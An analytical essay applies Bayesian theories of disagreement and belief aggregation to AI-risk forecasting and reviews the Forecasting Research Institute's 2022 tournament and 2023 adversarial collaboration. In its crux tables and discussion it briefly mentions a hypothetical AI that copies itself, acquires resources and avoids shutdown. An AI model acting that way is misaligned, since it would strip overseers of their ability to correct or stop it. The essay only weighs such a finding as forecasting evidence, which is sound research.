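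Ann's and Ben's hypotheses might also both leave out the truth. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that when a model is wrong, Bayesian beliefs based on it end up, under certain conditions, confined to a particular set of hypotheses. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows for a broad class of models that beliefs concentrate on the available hypotheses closest to the truth. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average rate at which evidence favors the truth over a hypothesis.

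Suppose development is safe, but a new law makes laboratories report every minor fault, so 50% of periods bring an incident. Ann and Ben again share their original likelihoods and don't account for the law. They consider only a dangerous course with incidents in 60% of periods and a safe one with incidents in 20%. The 50% they observe is closer to 60%, so both move towards H. Ann typically passes 99% confidence in H after about 30 periods, and Ben after about 45. A planner who saw two people with such different priors reach the same conclusion might take it as strong confirmation, even though both had overlooked the effect of the law.

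Beliefs may never settle. If incidents occurred in about 38.7% of periods, the evidence would favour neither hypothesis on average, and both forecasts would keep swinging between nearly 0% and nearly 100%. Berk also gives an example in which beliefs never converge. The planner's best protection is to compare her advisers' predictions with what happens. In the reporting law example, Ann and Ben would both keep predicting incidents in 60% of periods but see them in 50%, which should prompt them to look for a third hypothesis.

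### The same prior but different evidence

Aumann's theorem, which the first section introduced, applies to people who start with the same prior and see different evidence. Ann and Ben have different priors and see the same evidence, so the theorem does not prove that they must agree.

An example of Aumann's shows how people in the situation he describes can disagree for a while. Four states, numbered 1 to 4, are equally likely, and an event occurs only in states 1 and 4. The true state is 1. Cara can tell only whether the state is in the first two or the last two, so she gives the event a probability of one half. Dan can tell only whether the state is 4, and because he knows it isn't, he gives the event a probability of one third. Each can work out the other's probability, but doing so gives neither a reason to change their own.

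Their figures aren't common knowledge, though. As far as Dan knows, the state could be 3, in which case Cara wouldn't know whether his figure was one third or one. When they share their figures, Dan first announces one third, and both can rule out state 4. If Cara then repeats one half, both can also rule out state 3, because in that state she would now know that the event hadn't occurred. That leaves Dan with states 1 and 2, so he raises his figure to one half.

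The proof shows why this depends on a common prior. Cara and Dan have common knowledge that the state lies in some set S. Cara's possible pieces of information divide S into parts, and if her figure is common knowledge, it must be the same in every part. The probability of the event given S is an average over the parts, so it equals her figure. The same reasoning applies to Dan. Because Cara and Dan share a prior, they assign the event the same probability given S, so their figures are equal. Ann and Ben have different priors and may assign it different probabilities given S, so their figures need not match.

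Aumann himself thought that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as an indirect way of exchanging information, but not when people have "innate" differences in their priors. Ann and Ben have already told each other everything they know, so announcing their forecasts again won't bring them closer.

He also acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities. He considered whether they do so because they suspect each other of systematic errors in updating. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him that people may disregard information they find unpleasant.

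That habit would be enough to keep Ann's and Ben's forecasts apart even if every other assumption held. Suppose Ben ignores incidents but halves his odds after every quiet period, as Bayes' rule requires. After ten periods with six incidents, Ann would be at 91.9% and Ben at 0.06%, whereas Bayes' rule would have put him at 31.5%. The planner can't tell from his forecast alone whether he is ignoring the incidents or thinks they show that oversight works. To find out, she can ask him before each period how probable an incident is if H is true and if it is false, then check whether his next forecast follows from his answers.

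## Counting only the preferences that survive learning

Ann and Ben both want their bet, although it is certain to leave them worse off in total. Evidence they both see would end this agreement. Three incidents in a row would raise Ben's probability for H to 21.4%, above the 9% at which he would back out. Two quiet periods in a row would lower Ann's to 5.9%, below the 11% at which she would back out. A planner might therefore count only agreements that would survive such evidence.

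Marcus Pivato develops this idea in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*. He treats the state of the world as a random process, much like the record of incidents and quiet periods that Ann and Ben observe. People hold different beliefs about the probabilistic laws behind the process. As it unfolds, they update those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and their preferences between acts change too. Pivato replaces the ex ante Pareto principle with an "eventual Pareto" principle, which requires the planner to respect unanimous preferences only if they remain stable in the long run.

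He shows that a planner who obeys this principle must be a utilitarian, so her utility is a weighted sum of everyone else's, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The principle's only restriction on her beliefs is concordance, a weak condition on how far beliefs may differ. She doesn't have to average Ann's and Ben's probabilities or even stay between them, and could put H at 50% or 0.1%.

Suppose a safeguard lowers Ann's utility by 1 unit and Ben's by 3, and prevents a loss of 20 to each of them if H is true. Ann wants it if she thinks H is more than 5% likely, and Ben if he thinks H is more than 15% likely. Ann's probability is 20% and Ben's is 1%, so they disagree. A utilitarian planner who weighs them equally adds up their utilities and gets a threshold of 4/40, or 10%. She adopts the safeguard if she uses the linear pool of their probabilities, which is 10.5%, but not if she uses the geometric pool,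 which is 4.8%.

She also needs the weights, which the theorem doesn't determine. If she counted Ben's utility twice, the threshold would rise to 7/60, or 11.7%, and the linear pool would fall below it too.

### How learning supplies shared probabilities

Harsanyi's argument requires lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. Ann and Ben start with no such lotteries, at least for events that depend on H. But after a long record of incidents, they would both put the chance of an incident in the next period close to 60% if H is true, or close to 20% if it is false. An act whose outcome depends on whether an incident occurs in that period would then be almost a lottery in Harsanyi's sense. If Ann and Ben both preferred one such act to another, a difference in belief could no longer explain their agreement.

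Pivato and Tchouante explain the earlier result by treating long-run learning as a source of uncertainty about which people come to share beliefs. Harsanyi's reasoning, they note, requires the Pareto principle only for some source of this kind. Restricted Pareto, by contrast, applies to every event on which people agree, whatever the reason. This wider scope forces the planner to average beliefs and exposes her to complementary ignorance.

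The planner has only one utility function, so a conclusion about long-run lotteries can also apply to her decision about a licence. If she follows expected utility in Savage's sense, an outcome is worth the same to her whatever kind of uncertainty produced it. Once the lotteries have fixed how her utility depends on Ann's and Ben's, the same weighted sum applies to all her other choices. This would not follow if the value of an outcome could vary freely with the state, and Mongin's work on state-dependent values showed that this is a real possibility when the state is a disaster.

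Pivato deliberately doesn't specify how to combine beliefs, because he and Tchouante think the right way depends on the context. The planner would pool forecasts differently for two analysts with private evidence than for Ann and Ben, but she has no reason to change how she weighs anyone's interests.

### Concordance

Pivato and Tchouante explain concordance only roughly, as the requirement that the supports of people's beliefs have a common overlap. The support of a belief is, loosely, the set of possibilities that the person hasn't ruled out. Ann and Ben meet this requirement because each gives some probability to both H and not-H. The 20% and 0.12% from the adversarial collaboration differ by a factor of more than 160, but they don't by themselves violate the requirement, because neither is zero.

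It isn't enough for every two people to have a possible outcome in common. Suppose one adviser thinks AI development will either stay safe or go wrong gradually, a second thinks it will go wrong either gradually or suddenly, and a third thinks it will either stay safe or go wrong suddenly. Any two of them share a possibility, but all three share none, so whatever happens, at least one of them will have ruled it out in advance.

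Concordance is a much weaker condition than a common prior, but somebody still has to check that it holds. The previous section's two forecasters, who were certain of 30% and 75%, would not satisfy it.

### Roulette wheels and distant decimal digits

The planner could also look for shared probabilities that don't depend on learning. Mongin and Pivato assume such probabilities exist in their model of "twofold uncertainty", which has an objective source of uncertainty, such as a roulette wheel, and a subjective one, such as the course of AI development. If the planner respects unanimous preferences only over acts that depend on the objective source, her utility must again be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Everyone, including the planner, must hold the same beliefs about the objective source, but their beliefs about the subjective one need not be related.

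This model does not require waiting for evidence, but it takes the division between the two sources as given. Few people would dispute that a roulette wheel belongs on the objective side, but they might well dispute whether the failure rate of earlier software does. A planner who put it there would be treating a contested judgement as one that everyone shares.

Pivato and Tchouante derive shared probabilities from people's own beliefs. They build on an idea Henri Poincaré used in 1912 to explain why we can reasonably assign particular odds to a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it works. Mark Machina later applied the idea to decisions and called it "almost-objective uncertainty".

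Their example uses the decimal digits of an unknown number between 0 and 1. Suppose the number is the share s of the world's computing power that AI systems will use in 2040. Ann expects a high share, with a probability density of 2s. Ben expects a low one, with a density of 2(1 − s). They disagree sharply about the first digit after the decimal point but hardly at all about the later ones.

| Digit after the decimal point | Ann's probability of a 6, 7, 8 or 9 | Ben's probability |
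|---|---|---|
| First | 64% | 16% |
| Second | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| Third | 40.24% | 39.76% |
| Fourth | 40.024% | 39.976% |

Both probabilities approach 40% because four of the ten digits are 6 or above. Ann and Ben disagree about whether the share is high or low, and the first digit depends on that. The fourth digit runs through all ten values every time the share rises by a thousandth. Each of their densities is nearly flat over so small a range, so both Ann and Ben consider the ten values almost equally likely.

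To turn this into a general definition, take a sequence of ways to divide the possible states into K events, so that in the example the nth division depends on the nth digit. The sequence is almost-objectively uncertain if there are fixed probabilities q₁, …, q_K such that, for every belief under consideration,

the probability of the kth event in the nth division approaches qₖ as n grows.

An almost-objective act attaches the same K outcomes to these events at every n. As n grows, the value of the act to a person with utility function u approaches

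q₁u(x₁) + q₂u(x₂) + … + q_K u(x_K)

where xₖ is the outcome attached to the kth event. Nothing in this expression depends on what the person believes about the share, or about anything else. It is the expected utility of an ordinary lottery.

The corresponding Pareto principle is weak. It only requires that if, from some n onwards, everyone prefers one almost-objective act to another by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero, the planner must not have the opposite preference in the same lasting sense. Pivato and Tchouante also assume that there are two lotteries that everyone ranks in the same strict order. This should be easy to satisfy for AI risk, since almost everyone would prefer a small chance of human extinction to a large one.

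Under some technical conditions, they prove that the planner obeys this principle exactly when her utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with no negative weights, plus a constant. The proof reduces the problem to Harsanyi's setting. If the planner's utility were not such a sum, there would be two lotteries that everyone ranked one way and the planner the other. Almost-objective acts can imitate these lotteries as closely as necessary, so the planner would violate the principle. Some of the weights may be zero, so a planner who cared only about Ann would obey the principle, though under mild further conditions every weight must be positive.

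Unlike the 2022 result, this one doesn't need concordance. It holds even if people's beliefs don't overlap at all, so it covers the three advisers above. It does require beliefs to be spread out in the right way, which rules out someone who is certain that the share will be exactly 0.25. She would know every digit, so none would look random to her.

The planner also doesn't need to know her advisers' probabilities. She only has to know that their beliefs belong to a broad family, such as those with continuous densities, whereas to apply restricted Pareto she must find events on which they agree exactly.

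Private information also has little effect on preferences over almost-objective acts. Suppose Ann learns that the share will be above one half. Her probability that the first digit is 6 or more rises from 64% to 85%, but her probability that the third digit is 6 or more only moves from 40.24% to 40.16%. Pivato and Tchouante prove that such updates leave these preferences unchanged in the limit. Giving people different information therefore can't create a false agreement about these acts the way it did for the two auditors.

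### What the planner may believe

A utilitarian planner with no restrictions on her beliefs has a great deal of freedom. Pivato and Tchouante limit this freedom with a second principle, which they apply separately from the first. It covers only acts with two possible outcomes, where everyone, including the planner, prefers the same outcome. If every individual likes one such act at least as much as another with the same two outcomes, the planner must as well.

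Differences in interest can't distort these comparisons, because everyone wants the better outcome and cares only about its probability. Suppose one bet gives Ann and Ben the better outcome if H is true, and another gives it if a roulette ball lands in a section covering 20% of the wheel. Ann is indifferent and Ben prefers the wheel, so the planner must like the wheel at least as much as H. The planner's probability for H therefore can't be above 20%. The same comparison with a section covering 1% shows that it can't be below 1%.

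If everyone has a single probability for each event, the principle holds exactly when the planner's beliefs are a weighted average of the individuals' beliefs, with the same weights for every event. The result also covers people who hold a set of probabilities and prefer one act to another only if it does better under all of them. The planner's set must then lie within the closed convex hull of the individuals' sets, so it can contain only weighted averages of their probabilities and the limits of such averages.

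This is the linear pool again, but with the weights left open. The planner can match the geometric pool's 4.8% for H by giving Ann a weight of 0.2 and Ben 0.8. If she then updates on a warning incident by Bayes' rule, her forecast rises to 13.1%, which is a weighted average of Ann's and Ben's new forecasts with Ann's weight at 0.25. So she can follow both the principle and Bayes' rule, before and after the incident, if she lets the weights change.

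In other cases the principle rules out the geometric pool. For example, it requires the planner to keep the 10% that the experts on misuse and loss of control agreed on.

The second principle also brings back complementary ignorance. The two auditors had the same tastes and compared acts with the same two outcomes, so under this principle the planner must choose the useless repairs. This is a serious weakness in a rule for combining beliefs, since private information is one of the main reasons for consulting several people. Having two theorems, where Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler had one, is useful in practice because a planner who suspects that her advisers hold different information can drop the second principle and keep the first.

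A planner who keeps a whole set of probabilities must also decide how cautious to be. Suppose she accepts every probability for H from 1% to 20%, and the safeguard costs Ann and Ben 4 units in total and prevents a loss of 40. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is between 0.4 and 8. She adopts the safeguard if she judges by the worst case, but not if she judges by the best case. Pivato and Tchouante regard the choice between these as a third question, about prudence, which can't be settled by the ethics of welfare or by the evidence. Their theorems allow people to differ in how cautious they are too, and don't specify how cautious the planner should be.

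### What a planner facing AI risk can use

The eventual Pareto principle depends on an endless stream of evidence, which extinction would cut off. If H is true, Ann and Ben typically need about 23 periods before their forecasts come close together. If a dangerous course also carried a 10% chance of extinction in each period, they would have about a 9% chance of surviving that long. Each period they survived would also be evidence against H, which would slow their convergence.

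The possibility that AI kills everyone before they learn enough weakens the utilitarian conclusion less than it seems to. The principle concerns what people would still prefer if they kept learning, and a planner can accept it as a standard without expecting anyone to live that long. She can also reach the same conclusion from the decimal digits, without waiting. Anyone who rejects utilitarianism because of this possibility would also have to explain what is wrong with the almost-objective version.

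A harder problem is that the evidence may never show whether H is true. Pivato's model avoids this because the unfolding process is the state of the world, so an act's outcome depends on things that the process eventually shows. But if Ben reads incidents as a sign that oversight is working, a run of them makes Ann surer of H and Ben surer that H is false. Both then want their bet more, and further incidents will only strengthen their agreement to make it.

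A planner who applied the eventual Pareto principle to bets on H would then have to endorse this bet, despite the certain loss. She can avoid this by applying the principle only to acts whose outcomes depend on the public record, such as the number of incidents or the findings of an agreed audit. Ann's and Ben's forecasts of those will merge even while they disagree about H. But the more narrowly she applies the principle, the fewer of her policy choices it covers.

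Most of those policies must be decided well before the long run, and the eventual Pareto principle puts almost no constraint on how a planner treats present agreements. Consider a safeguard that costs Ann and Ben 1 unit each and prevents a loss of 200 to each of them if H is true. It is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%, so both want it now. If H is false, their agreement won't last. Two quiet periods in a row would change Ben's mind, and six would change Ann's. Nobody can say today whether their agreement would survive learning, so the principle doesn't require the planner to follow it, and a utilitarian planner who put the probability of H at 0.1% would reject the safeguard.

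She would have some trouble defending that decision. Ann and Ben have the same interests at stake and want the safeguard for the same reason, so their unanimity isn't spurious. They would stop wanting it only because they had learned that the danger wasn't there, much as people stop wanting insurance for a journey once it is over. Counting only the preferences that survive in the long run excludes bad bets, but it also excludes reasonable precautions.

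The two-outcome principle would fix this case by keeping the planner's probability between 1% and 20%, a range in which she adopts the safeguard whatever weights she gives Ann and Ben. It wouldn't settle whether to adopt the earlier safeguard, because that safeguard's 10% threshold lies inside the range. To decide on that one, she has to find out whether 20% or 1% is nearer the truth, or at least which adviser has better reasons.

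## What happened when AI risk forecasters exchanged arguments

A planner who wants to know whether Ann or Ben has the better reasons could have them argue and see who changes their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this with real forecasters twice, in 2022 and 2023. Both times the two sides still disagreed widely at the end. In the second project, the institute also measured how much the forecasters expected future evidence to reduce their disagreement.

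### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts about the near future, and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave participants a reason to share good arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* adds that participants competed in teams for money, and that the plan was for the two groups to converge on good predictions.

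Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that need not kill everyone, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views despite four months of discussion.

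Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

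The first of these patterns doesn't require bias, since a good Bayesian may expect the danger to arrive late. The second is harder to explain by different priors about AI, because a prior about AI contains no information about what other people believe.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested a simpler explanation. Many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and they had to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. When he wrote this, the institute had already run a second project, in April and May 2023, that dealt only with AI. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Risk Analysis* later published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

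The institute chose 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. It also chose 11 concerned participants whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the search for them began with staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Since the institute selected people for their disagreement, the gap between these groups doesn't measure how far experts and superforecasters disagree in general. The tournament's medians are a better guide.

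Every forecaster estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The project lasted eight weeks, and the institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics began by reading essays that argue for taking AI risk seriously, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe.

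| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, almost entirely because six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because, after GPT-4 came out, governments and the public were starting to take the risk more seriously than they had expected. One of the others cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which may well have come from the discussions. Everyone who forecast twice also took part in the debate, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the news.

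The most worried sceptic, at 2%, was close to the least worried concerned participant, at 2.4%, but the group medians remained far apart, at 0.12% and 20%. The odds at 20% are about 208 times the odds at 0.12%, so the median sceptic would need almost five independent incidents as strong as E to reach the concerned group's median.

### Finding and scoring the cruxes

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into precise questions that would resolve by 2030, and asked everyone to spend about ten minutes on each. They selected four questions for about an hour's work each, one of which would not resolve until 2070. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and what their forecast of existential catastrophe would be if the answer was "yes". The researchers used these answers and each participant's current forecast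 to calculate the forecast for a "no", because the "yes" and "no" forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one.

Rosenberg and colleagues score a crux by how much its answer should change a person's forecast. If C is the event that the answer is "yes", its value is

P(C) × D(yes) + P(not-C) × D(no)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new forecast from the old one. This gives changes in very small probabilities more weight than a plain difference in percentage points would. They then divide the result by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That gives the share of a person's uncertainty that she can expect the answer to remove.

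In Rosenberg and colleagues' worked example, someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown at 35%. She would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28% if AI showed this and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning the answer would therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty, which they count as a strong result. Learning whether an incident like E happens in one period would remove about 12% of Ann's uncertainty and 7% of Ben's. No question resolving by 2030 would remove nearly as much for the median member of either group. The table gives the median share of uncertainty removed by some of the best questions.

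| What might happen by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their forecast of catastrophe | 0% | 2.43% |
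| At least two major powers are formally at war for a year | 0% | 2.04% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a solution in theory | 0.01% | 1.51% |

Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Apart from the question about evaluators, each group's best questions were of little use to the other. The median person in each group would have learned nothing from the answers to six questions, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the US government would require tests before companies release AI systems.

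The best question for each person would do better, removing 9.5% of the median sceptic's uncertainty and 5.3% of the median concerned participant's. These figures are probably too high, because the largest of more than 30 rough estimates is likely to be an overestimate. Answers to the question about evaluators show how rough the estimates were. The organisers asked everyone this question twice, in almost the same words, and the median sceptic's forecast after a "yes" was 0.25% with ten minutes to think and 1% with an hour. With so few participants, Rosenberg and colleagues could not reliably rank many of the questions against each other.

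### How much the best crux should narrow the gap

The answer to a question can inform both sides without reducing their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculated how much each answer would change the disagreement within each of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The question that scored highest on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a test.

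The pair with the median result had the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To average the last two gaps, Rosenberg and colleagues needed one probability for the discovery. They took the geometric average of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives 22%. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On their own measure of disagreement, which again uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the reduction is 5.35%.

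Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives no date for convergence, but this figure directly measures how much the forecasters expect to learn from a specific piece of evidence by a deadline about seven years away. By their own estimates, they should expect that evidence to leave about 95% of their disagreement in place.

Even the 5% may be too hopeful from Yael's point of view. Under Bayes' rule, she can't expect her own forecast to fall, and Blake's forecast hardly moves whatever the evaluators find, so by her probabilities the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. By Blake's probabilities it falls to 20.9, because he thinks the evaluators will probably find nothing, which would lower Yael's forecast. The 5% is a compromise between her expectation of no convergence and his expectation that she will move toward him.

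By the same reasoning, anyone with a very low forecast must expect to keep it low, so a low forecast isn't a sign of stubbornness. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because any higher chance would put their current forecast above 0.1%.

Several cruxes together might close more of the gap, but we can't add up their effects. If evaluators find dangerous abilities, AI is also more likely to write and deploy new AI, and the participants didn't say what they would forecast if both happened.

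Some answers could push people further apart. Riley, a concerned participant whose forecast was 30%, would drop to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their forecasts and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic whose forecast was one in a billion, wouldn't change hers in either case and saw only a 1% chance that the researchers would change their minds. The calculation gives an expected increase of about 10% in their disagreement.

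Events that both groups consider unlikely would change their forecasts more, but not enough for them to agree. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise to 1.3%. If researchers found a widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 2%, which is still higher than the median sceptic's estimate after the two disasters.

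### Closer forecasts over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question that covered a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, halve the human population, or push average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
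| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the periods don't add up exactly to the total.

The broader definition accounts for much of the narrowing, even without the extra 900 years. The concerned group's median was over 160 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times theirs for the set of bad outcomes by 2100. The sceptics even gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to people misusing AI and causing a large fall in well-being this century.

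Broadening the question from extinction to mass death alone narrows the disagreement less. The median forecast that AI would kill over 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1% among sceptics and 32% in the concerned group. Many sceptics argued that killing everyone is extremely hard, but that explains only part of the disagreement.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected robots to lag behind, some important tasks to keep requiring people, and businesses to adopt new systems slowly. They also saw a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, perhaps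 because it cost too much or because governments agreed to hold it back, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

The similar totals of 30% and 40% shouldn't reassure a planner who has to decide about a licence this year, because waiting for better evidence is reasonable for someone who expects most of the danger after 2100 but not for someone who expects it by 2045. Given those totals, "sceptic" is also a slightly misleading name. Many of the sceptics found their own forecasts worrying, and one said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

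### Why the arguments changed so little

Alexander's objection about time looks weaker after the second project. Participants had the equivalent of one to several working weeks for a single subject. At the end, the organisers asked each side for the other side's best arguments, and the answers mostly matched what the other side had said. A longer project might still achieve more, particularly since the median concerned participant spent less than half as long on this one as the median sceptic.

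A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics left out an argument the concerned group had put first, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was that humanity will die out only if many things go wrong. Both groups treated the outcome they expected as the default and thought the alternative would require a long chain of events.

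This looks like a difference in priors. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both observations are true, and neither group was hiding information. But the participants had few shared facts that could settle which kind of past case AI most resembles.

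The conditional forecasts, however, show that the forecasters differed in more than their priors. If only their priors differed, the same news would change everyone's odds by the same factor. But if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael's odds on catastrophe would rise by about half and Blake's by about a tenth. The group medians show a different mismatch. The median sceptic's forecast would be ten times higher after a "yes" than after a "no", while the median concerned participant's would be 25% after a "yes" and just under 23% after a "no".

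Some concerned participants would be less worried if the evaluators found these abilities, because the tests would have worked in time. In our example, Ben reasoned the same way when he took an incident as a sign of good oversight. Participants were similarly split on what it would mean if world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Both camps had members who answered "more likely" and members who answered "less likely", so neither camp has a single way of reading the evidence.

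Some of these differences may come from unclear questions. Rosenberg and colleagues note that someone who already fears AI may imagine a "yes" as a model defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless event that only technically counts. They would then be forecasting different events. A planner can reduce this problem by asking her advisers to describe what they consider a typical "yes".

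Distrust of the other side's experts also played a part, though it didn't stop people working together. Most sceptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group, and just over half of the concerned group said the same about the sceptics. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't have changed their forecasts at all if those researchers had become much less worried. The best crux for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This can be reasonable, because someone whose judgement you trust has probably learned something important if she changes her mind. But the two groups may draw quite different conclusions from the same public change of opinion, because they disagree about whose opinion counts as evidence.

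The same things happen outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and asked whether the work had changed their beliefs or their opponents'. About 34% said it had, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One scholar said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds.

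The 22 people in the AI project were unusual because they disagreed so strongly, and because the institute picked them partly for being collaborative and paid them to listen to each other. Stakeholders with money or careers at risk might well change their forecasts less.

Stakeholders could still wait to see whose forecasts prove more accurate and then place more trust in those people's judgement. Most of the 2023 questions resolve by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute expects to learn from them which group was better at short-run forecasts. It leaves open how much that should affect anyone's view of 2100. So far the tournament gives little reason to expect a large effect, since the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

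## What events since 2022 have settled and what they have not

Four months of argument in the 2022 tournament changed few minds, but some of its questions have since resolved. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the 172. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated how fast AI would progress, superforecasters by more.

### Scoring the 2022 forecasts

Three questions were about standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems scored at gold-medal level in July 2025.

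| Result that occurred | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio between the groups, with each treated as a single forecaster. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A planner who had trusted the groups equally and now weights them by track record would raise the experts' weight on questions of AI progress from 50% to 79%.

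The four results were not independent, since better language models helped with all of them, so their ratios can't simply be multiplied. Doing so would give 65 and raise the experts' weight to over 98%. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported that some forecasting specialists see the missed AI forecasts of 2022 to 2026 as one big correlated failure. If they are right, the four results together provide little more evidence than one would.

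The experts' advantage didn't extend to other subjects. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extrapolated the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

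### From AI progress to catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe combines a view of how fast AI will progress with a view of how dangerous that progress would be. If F means that progress is fast, then

P(catastrophe) = P(F) × P(catastrophe | F) + P(not-F) × P(catastrophe | not-F)

An Olympiad medal is evidence for F. The planner learns much less from it about P(catastrophe | F), because people can expect the same medals whether they think advanced AI will be easy or hard to control.

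News that highly capable AI is coming may hardly change a sceptic's forecast of catastrophe, because she may already expect such AI. In the 2023 collaboration, both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Suppose a sceptic with that view puts existential catastrophe at 0.12% and then learns that such AI will certainly arrive by 2100. Even if her whole 0.12% came from futures with such AI, her forecast could rise only to 0.12%/0.9, or about 0.13%.

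News that powerful AI will arrive early could move her further. When the tournament's superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or something similarly transformative, would arrive by 2070, their median forecast of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, from 0.38% to somewhat over 1.5%. The AI experts' median was 3% without that assumption.

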